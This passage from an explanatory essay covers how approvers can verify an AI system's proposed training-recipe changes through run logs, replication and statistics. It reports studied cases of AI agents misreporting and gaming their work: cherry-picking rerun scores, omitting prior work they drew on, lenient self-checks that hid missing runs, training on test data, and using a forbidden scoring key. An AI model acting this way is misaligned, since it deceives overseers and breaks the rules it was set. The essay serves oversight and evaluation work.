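An approver can estimate the number of runs from the compute used. Suppose the invented proposal concerns a model like the one for which Lin and colleagues put a single run at about 45 chip-hours. The two scores in the write-up would then account for about 90 chip-hours. If the cluster recorded 450 chip-hours for the project, the system had enough compute for about eight more runs, and the approver should ask what they were.

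Suppose five of the eight runs used the new recipe with only the seed changed, and three used a different optimizer. The score of 62.5 is then the best of six runs of the new recipe. Every sentence about scores in the invented write-up is still literally accurate, but the case for the change is much weaker. The system also wrote that it chose the loss term over a new optimizer because the term acts directly on overconfidence, but it may have dropped the optimizer simply because those three runs scored worse.

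### The InnovationEval reruns

Something close to this happened in InnovationEval, an evaluation by the research organisation Epoch AI that tests whether AI agents can discover a new training technique. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises its early results. The researchers started from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique humans had recently published in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. They asked two agents that had never seen the SDPO paper, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to develop a post-training technique that would beat a strong existing baseline. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and had to do the whole job, from having the idea to implementing it, analysing the results and deciding when to stop.

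The researchers measured how much of SDPO's gain over the baseline each agent's own method achieved. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35%, but it made training significantly slower. When the researchers compared scores at similar wall-clock training times and counted only the part of the method that fell within the task, the figure dropped to 15%. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

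An approver needs run times as well as scores to notice a slowdown like Sol's. The loss term in the invented proposal adds some computation to every step, and the write-up doesn't include either recipe's run time. If the new recipe ran a fifth longer, the old one might have scored better with the same extra time.

Both agents nevertheless reported inflated results. When they struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, whose scores differ by chance. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, add that the agents submitted the best result on each dataset. The best of several noisy scores tends to be too high, and if each dataset's best score came from a different run, no single model achieved all the reported scores. Running one recipe with several seeds is good practice, and an approver should welcome such runs in a record, but the agents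 were wrong to report the best scores as if they were ordinary results.

In their transcripts, both agents recognised that the reruns would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and only for some metrics. Sol's write-up didn't mention its reruns.

The hint experiments left open whether models would also omit such things from a research write-up, where readers expect disclosure. Both agents here did so, to different degrees. Two agents on a single task is a tiny sample, but the task is much closer to an approver's situation than a multiple-choice exam is. A reader with the transcript could have read the crucial sentence there.

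Owen and Bye call the behaviour likely reward hacking, which means raising a score by a route that the task's designers didn't want. But they write that it is unclear how far it reflects intentional cheating, genuine confusion or incoherent behaviour. I think their caution is right, since even an incriminating line in a trace isn't a full account of what drove a model. The approver can discount the score without settling the matter, as Epoch did when it excluded the gains from reruns regardless of why the agents had made them.

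### Prior work that the write-up doesn't name

The InnovationEval write-ups also exaggerated how new the methods were. They described in detail mechanisms that did little, and they barely acknowledged existing work, even where the agents' own reasoning drew on it. Sol's small real gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods it had access to. Owen and Bye judge that the write-ups weren't directly untrue, so checking them one sentence at a time would have turned up few errors.

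Newer models released before Epoch finished its report had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. They showed signs of having memorised its details, so the task no longer required them to discover the technique. Neither GPT-6 Astra nor Fable 5.1 matched the original technique, though GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any agent. It derived its method from a partial reimplementation of SDPO and searched the starting code for "SDPO" while it worked, but its write-up didn't mention SDPO or acknowledge building on any existing method. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, gave up after several negative experiments, and then presented a change that contributed little to its score as its main novelty.

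Other people's earlier work on a method gives an approver evidence about where it fails, which is useful even if the approver doesn't care who had the idea first. The invented loss term penalises overconfident predictions, so it is closely related to label smoothing, which lowered the score on Safdar and Saadeldin's small network but raised it on their larger one. An approver who thinks the loss term is new won't know to look for that result.

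An unnamed source can also make the choice claim unfaithful, as when the system remembered a published method but wrote that it had reasoned its way from rare words to a loss term. This omission is the hardest to catch because recalling something from training leaves no file. Finding Astra's search for "SDPO" was lucky. Approvers can read the system's search queries and check which files it opened. They can also give a bare description of the method to a specialist or an unrelated model and ask what it resembles.

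### Real numbers in the wrong place

Agents often fail to match the numbers in a paper to the runs that produced them. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which nine agents wrote follow-up papers to fifteen scientific studies in fields such as plasma physics, quantum computing and scientific machine learning. Scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, supplied the research directions and the conditions for a good paper. The agents were told the rules in advance, including that numbers in the paper must trace to an entry in the logs. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed the integrity check.

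A paper failed the check if it failed any single item, so the 114 include minor slips as well as claims about experiments that were never run. In 90 papers the text didn't match the code, in 85 some reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the text described work as complete when the agent hadn't done it. Some papers had more than one of these faults. Alfaqeeh and colleagues went through the judge's reasons and found typical cases. One paper reported 400 epochs (passes through the training data) where the logs showed 320. Another reported ten seeds when the agent had run nine, and a third reported an "identical schedule" for conditions whose schedules differed. All of these errors matter when judging whether a new recipe was compared fairly with its baseline.

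The judge was an AI system, GPT-6 Astra, which was also one of the nine agents and wrote the papers that passed most often. To see how much this affected the results, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the papers again. Claude passed 12 of them, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. Both found the fewest faults in papers by OpenAI's agents, so on this sample the judges agreed more closely on the ranking of the agents than on the pass rate.

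Rates of misreporting vary widely with the task and with what counts as a failure. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark, MLR-Bench, in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of the cases inspected. A proposal for a training change probably has more in common with the research benchmarks, because the agent works for a long time and then has to write a persuasive account of its work, but neither figure is an estimate for such proposals.

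Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that about four in five unsupported numbers are real numbers taken from the wrong experiment, metric or run, although people usually call these failures fabrication. They labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand and found that 45 were settings or extraction errors. They traced 158 of the remaining 211 to the right source. Another 47 were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run, and only 6 had no source in the files. The four-in-five estimate corrects for how they drew the sample.

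| What the agent's paper reported | What the number was in the files |
|---|---|
| The error of the proposed method, 0.045 | A standard deviation from a different ablation run |
| The accuracy of the proposed method's quantum state, 0.9992 | The baseline's value for the same quantity |
| An average over three seeds | The value from one seed |
| A cost multiplier of 1.57 | A timer reading of 1.57 seconds |

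An approver who searched the files for these numbers would have found them all and checked no further. In the labelled samples, 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers passed a plain search.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that also compares context. It takes the words around a number in the paper and the words attached to a matching number in a result file, such as its label and the file's name. If *C* is the set of words from the paper and *E* the set from the file, the score is

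|*C* ∩ *E*| / (√|*C* ∪ *E*| · √|*C*|),

which is the number of shared words, scaled down when there are many words in all. For the invented write-up, *C* might be "new", "recipe", "benchmark" and "score". A file entry labelled with exactly those four words scores 4 / (√4 · √4) = 1, while a timer that happens to read 62.5 scores 0. The checker then repeats the search with up to ten false values close to the real one, such as 62.3 and 62.7. It certifies a number only if the score is at least 0.12 and no false value scores as high.

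Of the 85 labelled numbers that the checker certified, 78 were traceable. But it certifies only about a quarter of all results, and most of the others are traceable too (57% in the held-out test sample, after weighting). An approver should treat a missing certificate as a reason to look the number up by hand. The checker has particular trouble with records full of similar scores, because false values also match something in them. A training project with dozens of runs of one recipe will produce such a record.

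Given the same evidence, Claude Opus 5.5 recognised more of the traceable numbers than the checker did (about 95%), but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted only 7. On numbers that the researchers hadn't used for tuning, the two were right in 51 of the 52 cases where they agreed. It seems sensible to let the checker certify what it can and have a model sort the rest for human attention.

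A write-up's headline figures aren't a reliable sample of all its numbers. The official judge scored Claude Opus 5.5's papers nearly as high as Sol's, but the checker certified only 14% of the numbers in Opus 5.5's papers, compared with 63% in Sol's. The judge applied only two or three tests of traceability to each paper. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect that Opus 5.5 reports its main results correctly and is less careful with the rest, though they call this a hypothesis that needs its own labelled sample. In a training write-up, the rest would include the baseline's score and the number of seeds, both of which the approver needs.

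No check of this kind would have caught the InnovationEval reruns. The best of six seeds is a real benchmark score for the new recipe, and it is correctly labelled in the files. In the invented example, an entry labelled "new recipe benchmark score seed 4" would still score 0.82. Tracing the number confirms where it came from, but the approver can learn that it was the best of six only by listing the other five runs.

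This may help explain why the two evaluations disagree. Both agents in InnovationEval reported selectively, but in *Into the Unknown* the judge recorded selective reporting in only 5% of the items that tested for it. Differences between the tasks are probably part of the reason. About half of the scientists' directions were exploratory, with no single score to raise, whereas InnovationEval gave its agents a baseline to beat, which most proposals for training changes also have. The records may also have been too thin for the judge to find unreported runs. Lee and colleagues found that 128 of the 135 papers lacked adequate versions of the required files, such as logs for each seed or a list of what the agent had attempted.

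### Reading the paper without the logs

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tried to measure how much an auditor gains from the record. They looked for four faults in AI-run research: choosing easy benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, choosing flattering metrics, and selecting results after seeing them. A language model detecting such faults was right 51% of the time, about chance, when given only the finished paper, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. The logs helped with selection faults, and the code helped further where the implementation was wrong or didn't match the evaluation.

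These figures are for an AI auditor, and a human expert might do better or worse. Even with the full record, the auditor got a quarter of its verdicts wrong, so access to the record doesn't guarantee that a reader will understand it. But the gap between 51% and 74% is large. That makes sense because a selective report can contain nothing false, so readers often can't detect the fault from the text alone.

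To study the faults under controlled conditions, Luo and colleagues invented a classification task that no model could have seen in training. They ran it on two open-source research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. To test for leakage, they flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data, so an honest method should score at most about 80% or 70%. They found no leakage. One Agent Laboratory run reported 71.0% accuracy, above the 70% ceiling, but the researchers read its code and found that it had used only a subset of the data. In another run, the system had created a synthetic dataset, with a note in the log about faster training. Neither run's paper disclosed this. The AI Scientist v2 did similar things in five runs. An approver who traces a score to the right run should therefore also check which data the run used.

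To test how the systems select results, Luo and colleagues took five candidate studies that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then made a second version with the test scores reversed, so that the study with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score, and gave both versions to the part of each system that picks what to report. Researchers are supposed to make such choices using validation data and leave the test data alone until the end, so reversing the test scores should have changed nothing. Both systems systematically favoured studies with strong test scores, even when the training or validation results were weak.

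In these systems, the code around the model does the cherry-picking. Because that code passes the model the best result, the model never has to write "I'll report the best one", and its trace may show no sign of the selection. An approver should ask for the code that ranks and filters experiments, and check whether it had access to the benchmark used to support the final claim. Both systems are old by the standards of 2026, but InnovationEval found similar behavior in much newer models.

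Experts can sometimes suspect, without seeing any logs, that a write-up misrepresents what was run. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and asked the original authors to review the resulting papers, a method they call shadow evaluation. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model credits and further credits for GPUs. They did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, the reviewer David Africa wrote that the results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices". He also found the prose so heavily hedged that it often obscured "what was actually done and found".

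Africa had worked on the same research question himself, which few approvers will have done. He also knew that an AI had written the paper, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers in this position may prefer their own approach. Two papers are too few to estimate a rate. His second complaint is still useful to an approver, because a document can include many caveats without making clear which experiments the agent ran.

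The agents also had instructions to send drafts to AI reviewers. Across dozens of rounds, their self-review never recommended acceptance. One outside tool was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts. R&D World reports that the agents gave it too much weight and cited it in their final reports. The approver should treat a favourable review in a write-up like any other result and ask how many reviews there were.

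Reading all the logs takes a long time. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a summary by some of the same researchers, reports that the team spent over a hundred hours on the agents' logs. Nobody will do that for each proposed change to a training recipe. One answer is to have the agent build an audit trail as it works, so that each claim in the write-up points to the runs behind it. Yin and colleagues proposed such a format in 2026 and sketched a checker for it, but did not build or test the checker, according to Alfaqeeh and colleagues. Such a trail would save the approver most of the searching, but the agent would still create the links, so somebody would have to follow a sample of them to the logs.

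### Predictions written before the run

The record of runs shows what the system did, but it may not show what results it predicted. The system can revise its explanation after the scores come in without changing any of the numbers, and a reader of the final text can't tell. If the system writes down its prediction before the run, the approver can compare it with the final explanation.

Suppose the invented system had written, before any training, that it expected the data filter to give most of the gain, perhaps one point, but its write-up credits the loss term. The system may have learned something from a run in the meantime, in which case the record should contain that run. If no run separated the effect of the filter from that of the loss term, the new explanation has no basis in the recorded results, and the approver has good reason to treat it as a post hoc justification.

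A useful prediction specifies the change, the metric, the expected size of the effect and the number of seeds. It also specifies how the system will choose which result to report and what outcome would count as failure. The rule for choosing the result is easy to forget. If Fable 5 and Sol had committed to reporting the average of all runs of a recipe, the reruns would have done no harm, and reporting the best score in the write-up would have visibly broken that commitment.

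Some tasks in *Into the Unknown* required a plan file timestamped before the evaluation runs. The agent failed 27% of the judge's integrity items that tested whether it had kept to its stated method. A judge can find such departures only if it has a plan to compare with what was run.

In one of these cases, Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings each, but the program it wrote to launch the experiments included them at only one setting. It then wrote a second program to check that the work was complete, and took the list of expected runs from the launcher instead of the plan. The checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned experiments had never started, and the agent relied on that result in later reviews. Lee and colleagues found lenient self-checking of this general sort in 58 of the 64 agent transcripts they read. An approver should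 compare the runs with the original plan, using a list that the proposing system didn't generate from its own code.

Advance predictions also have weaknesses. A system can run small trials first and write its "prediction" once it knows roughly what will happen. If the trials ran on the same cluster, the approver can detect this by checking whether the first job is dated earlier than the plan. A vague prediction, such as "this should improve calibration", will fit almost any outcome. A system that writes a separate prediction for each of forty runs will nearly always have one that came true, so the approver has to count the predictions as well as the runs.

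A correct prediction does not show that the stated reason for a change was the real one. A system that remembers a published method can predict its effect quite accurately without disclosing the source.

Giving the plan too much weight could also penalize honesty. In one *Into the Unknown* task, GPT-5.6 Sol found that its method beat the baseline on one split but lost to it on the full dataset. It made substantial attempts to improve the method, then reported in its paper that it had missed its targets. Lee and colleagues count this as a failure to backtrack, which it may have been as research, but it is close to ideal for an approver because the paper discloses the shortfall. A departure from the plan or a failed prediction should count against a proposal mainly when the write-up omits it.

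### Records to demand

Public AI research systems are seldom released with the seeds, traces and intermediate outputs that this comparison needs, according to a 2026 survey by Ding and colleagues that Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite. An outsider with only the code can repeat an experiment but can't learn how many times the system had already run it. An approver inside the company that runs the system can check more, because the files stay on the company's machines until someone deletes them. The approver should therefore ask, before the project starts, for the files to be kept. If a record is missing, the claims that depend on it are unverified but not necessarily false.

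For a training or architecture change, the approver should ask for:

- the cluster's own list of jobs, with start and end times and chip-hours, including the jobs that crashed or that the system cancelled
- the seed, settings, code version and exact data for every run, with any subset or synthetic data marked
- every score on every dataset and checkpoint, together with the program or rule that chose which ones to report
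- a table that links each number in the write-up to its run and metric, and gives the number of runs behind each average
- a comparison of the old and new code and data, so that a change nobody mentioned (in the invented proposal, perhaps a fourth one) has a chance of turning up
- the plan and predictions, in a copy that someone other than the proposing system has stored since before the first run
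- the reasoning traces and tool calls, including search queries and the papers and files that the system opened
- all the reviews of the work that the system asked for, including the ones it didn't quote

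## Repeating the claimed result

Someone has to train both recipes again and compare them to find out what the invented recipe would score on its next run, because even a full run record can't show that. How they set up the comparison determines which faults in the original result they can discover.

### Setting up the comparison

An engineer on the approver's side can let another AI agent do most of the work, but the proposing system shouldn't control anything that affects the score, such as the test data, the scoring program or the decision about when to stop. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes experiments at Anthropic with this kind of separation. The AI researchers submitted trained models, and a separate evaluator loaded each one, ran the tests and returned the scores.

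The engineer should take the code, settings and data from the run record but use new seeds, because reusing the seed behind the 62.5 would mostly reproduce the same luck. The engineer should also choose the number of runs before starting and report all of them. The old recipe's score of 61.0 may come from a different setup, so the engineer should also do new runs of that recipe on the same machines and with the same software.

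A proposal that changes the loss needs an extra precaution, because a recipe can't be judged by a loss that it redefines. In *Progress over Points*, Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025) had language models rewrite a program that trains a small language model as fast as possible. Their evaluator inserts its own loss function and validation data when the program runs, whatever the program contains. They accept that this also blocks honest improvements to the loss. For the invented proposal, the engineer can train with the new loss term but score both recipes on the same benchmark and with the same ordinary loss.

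### Rerunning the code and rebuilding the method

A rerun, which uses the original code with new seeds, catches different faults from a reimplementation, which is new code written from the description of the method.

| Fault in the original result | Rerun with new seeds | Reimplementation |
|---|---|---|
| The score came from a lucky seed | Catches it | Catches it |
| The write-up omits a step that matters | Misses it, because the code still performs the step | Catches it, because the gain fails to appear |
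| The training data contains test questions | Misses it | Catches it if the new team collects its own data |
| A bug handicaps the baseline | Misses it | Catches it if the new code doesn't share the bug |
| The scoring program is wrong | Misses it | Misses it unless the new team also rewrites the scoring program |

AI agents asked to improve a model may contaminate its training data with test data. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours on one Nvidia H100 chip to post-train a small model for a given benchmark. The rules forbade training on the test data, and an AI judge read the agents' code to check. In an extended round of evaluations, the judge flagged contamination 23 times across five agents. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of a science test and repeated them ten times in its training data, with a comment in the code that the aim was to overfit.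 Claude Opus 4.6 had the best overall score and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. In one case it renamed the functions in copied coding problems but left the logic and test cases unchanged.

Rerunning any of these programs would reproduce the inflated score on every seed. The fault can also occur without intent to cheat. GPT-5.1 Codex Max often trained on the test data of a function-calling benchmark, apparently because the public dataset labels that data "train". Rank and colleagues acknowledge that their judge may have missed some cases and wrongly flagged others.

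They found other kinds of rule-breaking. After its own training attempts failed, Kimi K2.5 submitted a model that the developer had already post-trained. GPT-5.1 Codex Max used an API key meant only for scoring to generate training data, several hours after writing in its trace that this was forbidden. A rerun would repeat both shortcuts, but an engineer who started from the base model and the written description would not repeat them.

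Bugs in the baseline can be much harder to notice. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) retested ten optimizers that compete with AdamW, the standard choice for language models. The developers of one of them, Sophia, had claimed a twofold speed-up. They had tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their code didn't fully shuffle the training data, which made the best learning rate for AdamW much lower. With fully shuffled data, Wen and colleagues found no significant speed-up from Sophia on models below half a billion parameters. Rerunning the original code would have repeated the shuffling problem.

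A failed reimplementation is harder to interpret than a failed rerun. The write-up may have left out a setting, the original gain may have depended on a bug, or the new team may have made a mistake. Rerunning the code first makes sense because it takes little human work and a failure is strong evidence against the claimed result. If the rerun succeeds and the reimplementation doesn't, the engineer can swap parts between the two programs until the gain appears or disappears.

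### How much luck can add

Suppose the scores of repeated runs in the invented project have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, which is realistic for a small model. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), the standard deviation across three training seeds on a coding benchmark was about 0.7 to 1.0 points for models with 7 billion parameters and below 0.5 points for models with 32 billion.

Some projects are noisier. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes training a 35-billion-parameter model three times with the same configuration, changing only the seed. The scores varied more between these runs than they did with any change to the data or recipe in the study. Yet all three models wrote their reasoning entirely in Greek, as intended, and at about the same length. An approver therefore needs to know how much the particular score cited in the write-up varies between runs, because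 another measure of the same model may vary much less.

Now suppose that the new recipe is no better than the old one, and that the system ran it several times and reported the best score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the expected best score lies above the true average by a known number of standard deviations:

| Runs | Expected best, in standard deviations above the average | In points, with a standard deviation of 0.8 |
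|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.27 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.5 |
| 40 | 2.16 | 1.7 |

The best of 20 runs is expected to show the claimed 1.5-point gain by luck alone. A single run of a recipe no better than the old one would beat the old recipe's average by that much only about 3% of the time, but the best of 20 would do so about 46% of the time. The same holds if the system tried 20 different recipes that had no effect. If some of them do help, the gain in the best result is partly real and partly luck.

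Picking the best rerun also inflated the scores in InnovationEval, and some of Anthropic's automated researchers tried it. Chen and colleagues' monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating, and in 26 of these an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a better score by chance. One lucky rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard, though none of the flagged methods became a reported result. Chen and colleagues note that even without cheating, the reported results are biased upwards because each problem's result is the best of roughly 150 scored methods.

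The search in *Progress over Points* was larger still. The best of about 900 programs trained the model to the required loss in 172.68 seconds, while the fastest existing program took 175.2. To judge how much of the 2.5-second difference is luck, an approver would need to know how much repeated timings of a single program vary.

Fresh runs remove the bias from picking a winner, because the engineer chose the recipe before running them. But including the original 62.5 in the new average would bring back some of that bias.

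### How many runs are enough

Let *σ* be the standard deviation between runs, *δ* the true gain and *n* the number of runs of each recipe. The average of *n* runs has a standard error of *σ*/√*n*, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of *σ*√(2/*n*).

By the usual convention, a difference counts as real if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Two equally good recipes will differ by that much only 5% of the time. If the true gain were exactly 1.96 standard errors, though, the measured gain would fall short about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the true gain has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

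*δ* = (1.96 + 0.84) · *σ*√(2/*n*)

Solving for *n* gives

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²*σ*²/*δ*²

With *σ* = 0.8 and *δ* = 1.5, this is 2 × 7.84 × 0.64 / 2.25 = 4.5, so the engineer needs about 5 runs of each recipe. A gain of 0.5 points is one third as large and takes about nine times as many runs, which is about 41 of each recipe, or 82 in total.

The formula treats *σ* as known. In a small replication, the engineer has to estimate it from the same few runs, and a test that allows for this needs about six runs of each recipe instead of five.

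The gain in the write-up may be inflated, so the engineer should not plan the replication around that figure alone. Suppose the true gain is 0.5 points and the engineer runs each recipe five times. The chance of a significant result is only about 17%, so the replication will probably fail even though the recipe helps. Its 95% interval will extend about one point either side of the measured gain, so a measured gain of 0.6 would be compatible with both no effect and the original claim. The approver should decide the smallest worthwhile gain beforehand and choose enough runs to detect it.

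### Randomness in the test

Reasoning models usually choose their words partly at random, so a single trained model can get different scores each time it is run on the same test. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine models on mathematics benchmarks with 20 seeds each. Changing only the evaluation seed, which affects how a finished model answers but not how it was trained, produced standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points. Scores varied most on two competition tests with 30 and 40 questions, where a single question is worth 3.3 or 2.5 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging over at least ten seeds on tests this small.

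Hardware also affected the scores. Across five computing clusters, the 30-question score varied by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another, even after averaging over seeds. Changing the evaluation software lowered one model's score from 22.2% to 17.7%. If the old recipe is scored on one cluster and the new recipe on another, the switch in hardware could easily affect the result more than the new recipe does.

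They then retested published claims under uniform conditions. The OpenRS paper had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several benchmarks from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. On the 30-question test, the starting model averaged 28.7% and the three OpenRS models averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, which isn't a significant improvement. Another retested method, DeepScaleR, did improve the same starting model, raising its average to 37.0% and also improving its results on other benchmarks.

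Averaging over evaluation seeds gives a better estimate of how good one trained model is, but it doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs. The engineer therefore needs to repeat the training as well.

Neither kind of repetition changes the questions. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test for models that interpret images and video, reports that one model's scores had standard deviations below 0.5 points across three runs. It warns against using this figure to compare two models, because the choice of questions is the main source of uncertainty and all three runs used the same ones. If the invented benchmark has 1,000 questions, a 1.5-point gain is a net increase of 15 correct answers. More training runs would measure the gain on those 1,000 questions more precisely but wouldn't show whether it extends to other questions.

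The engineer can estimate this uncertainty with a bootstrap. A program draws 1,000 questions at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference between the recipes. It does this thousands of times. If the gain often disappears in these resamples, it depends on a small number of questions.

### A fair baseline

A replication can confirm the reported numbers and still mislead if the baseline was badly tuned. Wen and colleagues suspected this problem with optimizers claimed to train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. They found that changing only AdamW's learning rate in a widely copied recipe for a 100-million-parameter model could make training up to twice as fast. A speed-up of that size from a new optimizer could therefore be due entirely to poor tuning of the baseline.

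They tuned every optimizer the same way. They started from settings close to those its developers had published, varied one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until nothing helped. Giving all the optimizers identical settings would have been unfair, because their best settings differ. For example, weight decay, which shrinks the model's parameters slightly at each step, worked best at about 0.6 for the optimizer Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW.

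To measure each optimizer's speed-up over AdamW, they fitted a curve for how AdamW's loss falls with more training data. They then calculated how much data AdamW would need to match the other optimizer's loss, and divided that by the amount the other optimizer had used. By this measure, no optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW.

Wen and colleagues also found that loss curves can cross late in training as the learning rate falls, so an optimizer that is ahead halfway through may finish behind. An engineer who stops all the runs early to save money could approve the worse recipe.

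Another careful comparison, by Semenov and colleagues, ranked the optimizers differently. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the difference to batch size, the amount of data used for each update to the model. An approver should therefore check that the replication's batch size is close to that of the planned training run.

PostTrainBench shows how much the choice of baseline can matter when judging the work of AI agents. Averaged over four models and seven benchmarks, the models scored 7.5% before post-training, and the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised this to 23.2%. But the original models reached 18.1% when the researchers simply put a few worked examples in the prompt. Many of their failures had come from answering in the wrong format. Against this baseline, the agent's gain is 5.1 points rather than 15.7. The official post-trained versions of the same models scored 51.1%.

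These agents date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may well do better. The overall averages were fairly stable, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points over three runs for Opus 4.6, but its function-calling score had a standard deviation of 17.8. A reader could therefore predict little about the next run on that benchmark from a write-up of one successful run.

For the invented proposal, the approver should ask how many settings the system tried with the new loss term, then try the same number with the old recipe. If the system tried ten learning rates for the new recipe and left the old one at its inherited rate, the 1.5 points may come from the tuning rather than the new loss term.

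### Larger models and other settings

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang and colleagues used one shared codebase to compare more than 40 proposed improvements to the Transformer, the network design behind most language models. Many that had helped in their inventors' tests brought no improvement. Narang and colleagues suggested that some modifications may depend on details of a particular implementation or help only on the original task.

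Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with newer ideas and larger models. They compared 19 modifications with an unchanged model of 1.2 billion parameters by average score on 12 benchmarks. Three runs of the unchanged model had a standard deviation of 0.21 points. Six modifications scored at least two standard deviations above the unchanged model, six scored at least two below it, and seven were in between.

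With 19 comparisons, about one should pass the usual 5% significance threshold by chance, so Zhao and colleagues divided the threshold by 19. Only two improvements, HybridNorm and Softpick, remained significant. When the team tried both at 3 billion parameters, training with HybridNorm broke down on all three seeds. Softpick, which had gained 0.9 points at the smaller size, trained normally.

Even the evidence for Softpick is weaker than it looks. The calculation behind its strict pass treats a standard deviation from three runs as exact. A direct comparison of three Softpick runs with three baseline runs gives a *p*-value of 0.0053, which misses the corrected threshold of 0.0026. However, Zhao and colleagues didn't tune the settings for each modification, and Wen and colleagues' results suggest that this could have hidden some real gains. HybridNorm might also have trained stably with different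 settings.

A gain can shrink as models get larger, even if nothing breaks. The best optimizers in Wen and colleagues' study were 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters, where they no longer improved benchmark scores. A curve fitted to these results predicts that Muon, one of the leading optimizers, would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. That is larger than any model they tested, and they note that the developers of Kimi K2, a very large model, chose a variant of Muon. Still, an approver deciding about a large model should ask for the gain at two or more smaller sizes. If it falls steadily from one size to the next, a successful replication at the smallest size is weak evidence that the change will help the large model.

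### Tests that the system never saw

A system that works towards one benchmark for long enough may find changes that help only on that benchmark. Hochlehnert and colleagues found this pattern when comparing the 2024 and 2025 editions of a mathematics competition. A method called LIMR raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 20.7% to 30.7% on the 2024 questions, but its score on the 2025 questions fell from 8.7% to 7.8%. OpenThinker, which trains a model on worked solutions from a stronger one, raised a different model's score by about 18 points on both editions.

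Chen and colleagues designed their experiments to detect such failures. Teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours on one alignment failure at a time, such as deception, sycophancy or compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's refusals). Each method they proposed got about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents saw scores on three to five benchmarks but never the test questions. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated

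(score − baseline) / (perfect score − baseline),

which is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved. It then ranked the methods by the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that failed to improve even one benchmark scored zero overall.

The researchers kept another benchmark hidden from the agents. For all ten alignment failures, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on this benchmark. The gains also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The researchers also tested the models with Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and talks to the model under test, and a judge model scores the tested model's worst behaviour. The trained models did better than the untrained ones in almost every comparison.

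For the Petri audits and the larger models, Chen and colleagues chose whichever of the leading methods had done best on the hidden benchmark. They point out that this made the hidden benchmark part of the selection, which left Petri as the test that hadn't been used to choose a method. Similarly, if a system learns during approval that its proposal failed a hidden test and submits a revised version, that test is no longer fully independent, and the approver needs another one.

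Using several benchmarks was important to this success. When one team worked towards a single benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model reads), its best method achieved 70.9% of the possible improvement on that benchmark. The same method achieved −11.9% and 2.0% on two related benchmarks, but 69.4% on a third. An approver who happened to use only the third as a hidden test would have concluded that the method worked generally.

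High benchmark scores also stopped predicting much at the top of the rankings. On Petri's deception audit, where lower scores are safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method 5.4 and the winning method 5.7. The difference between the two methods is well within the margin of error. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of two alignment failures and leave open whether the benefit of higher benchmark scores really levels off. The result gives an approver a reason not to choose between two good proposals based on a small difference in benchmark scores.

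They also tried something close to an AI system working on its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the released model. This time it was working directly towards the Petri audit, so the 65% is its best score on a known target, not a result on an unseen test.

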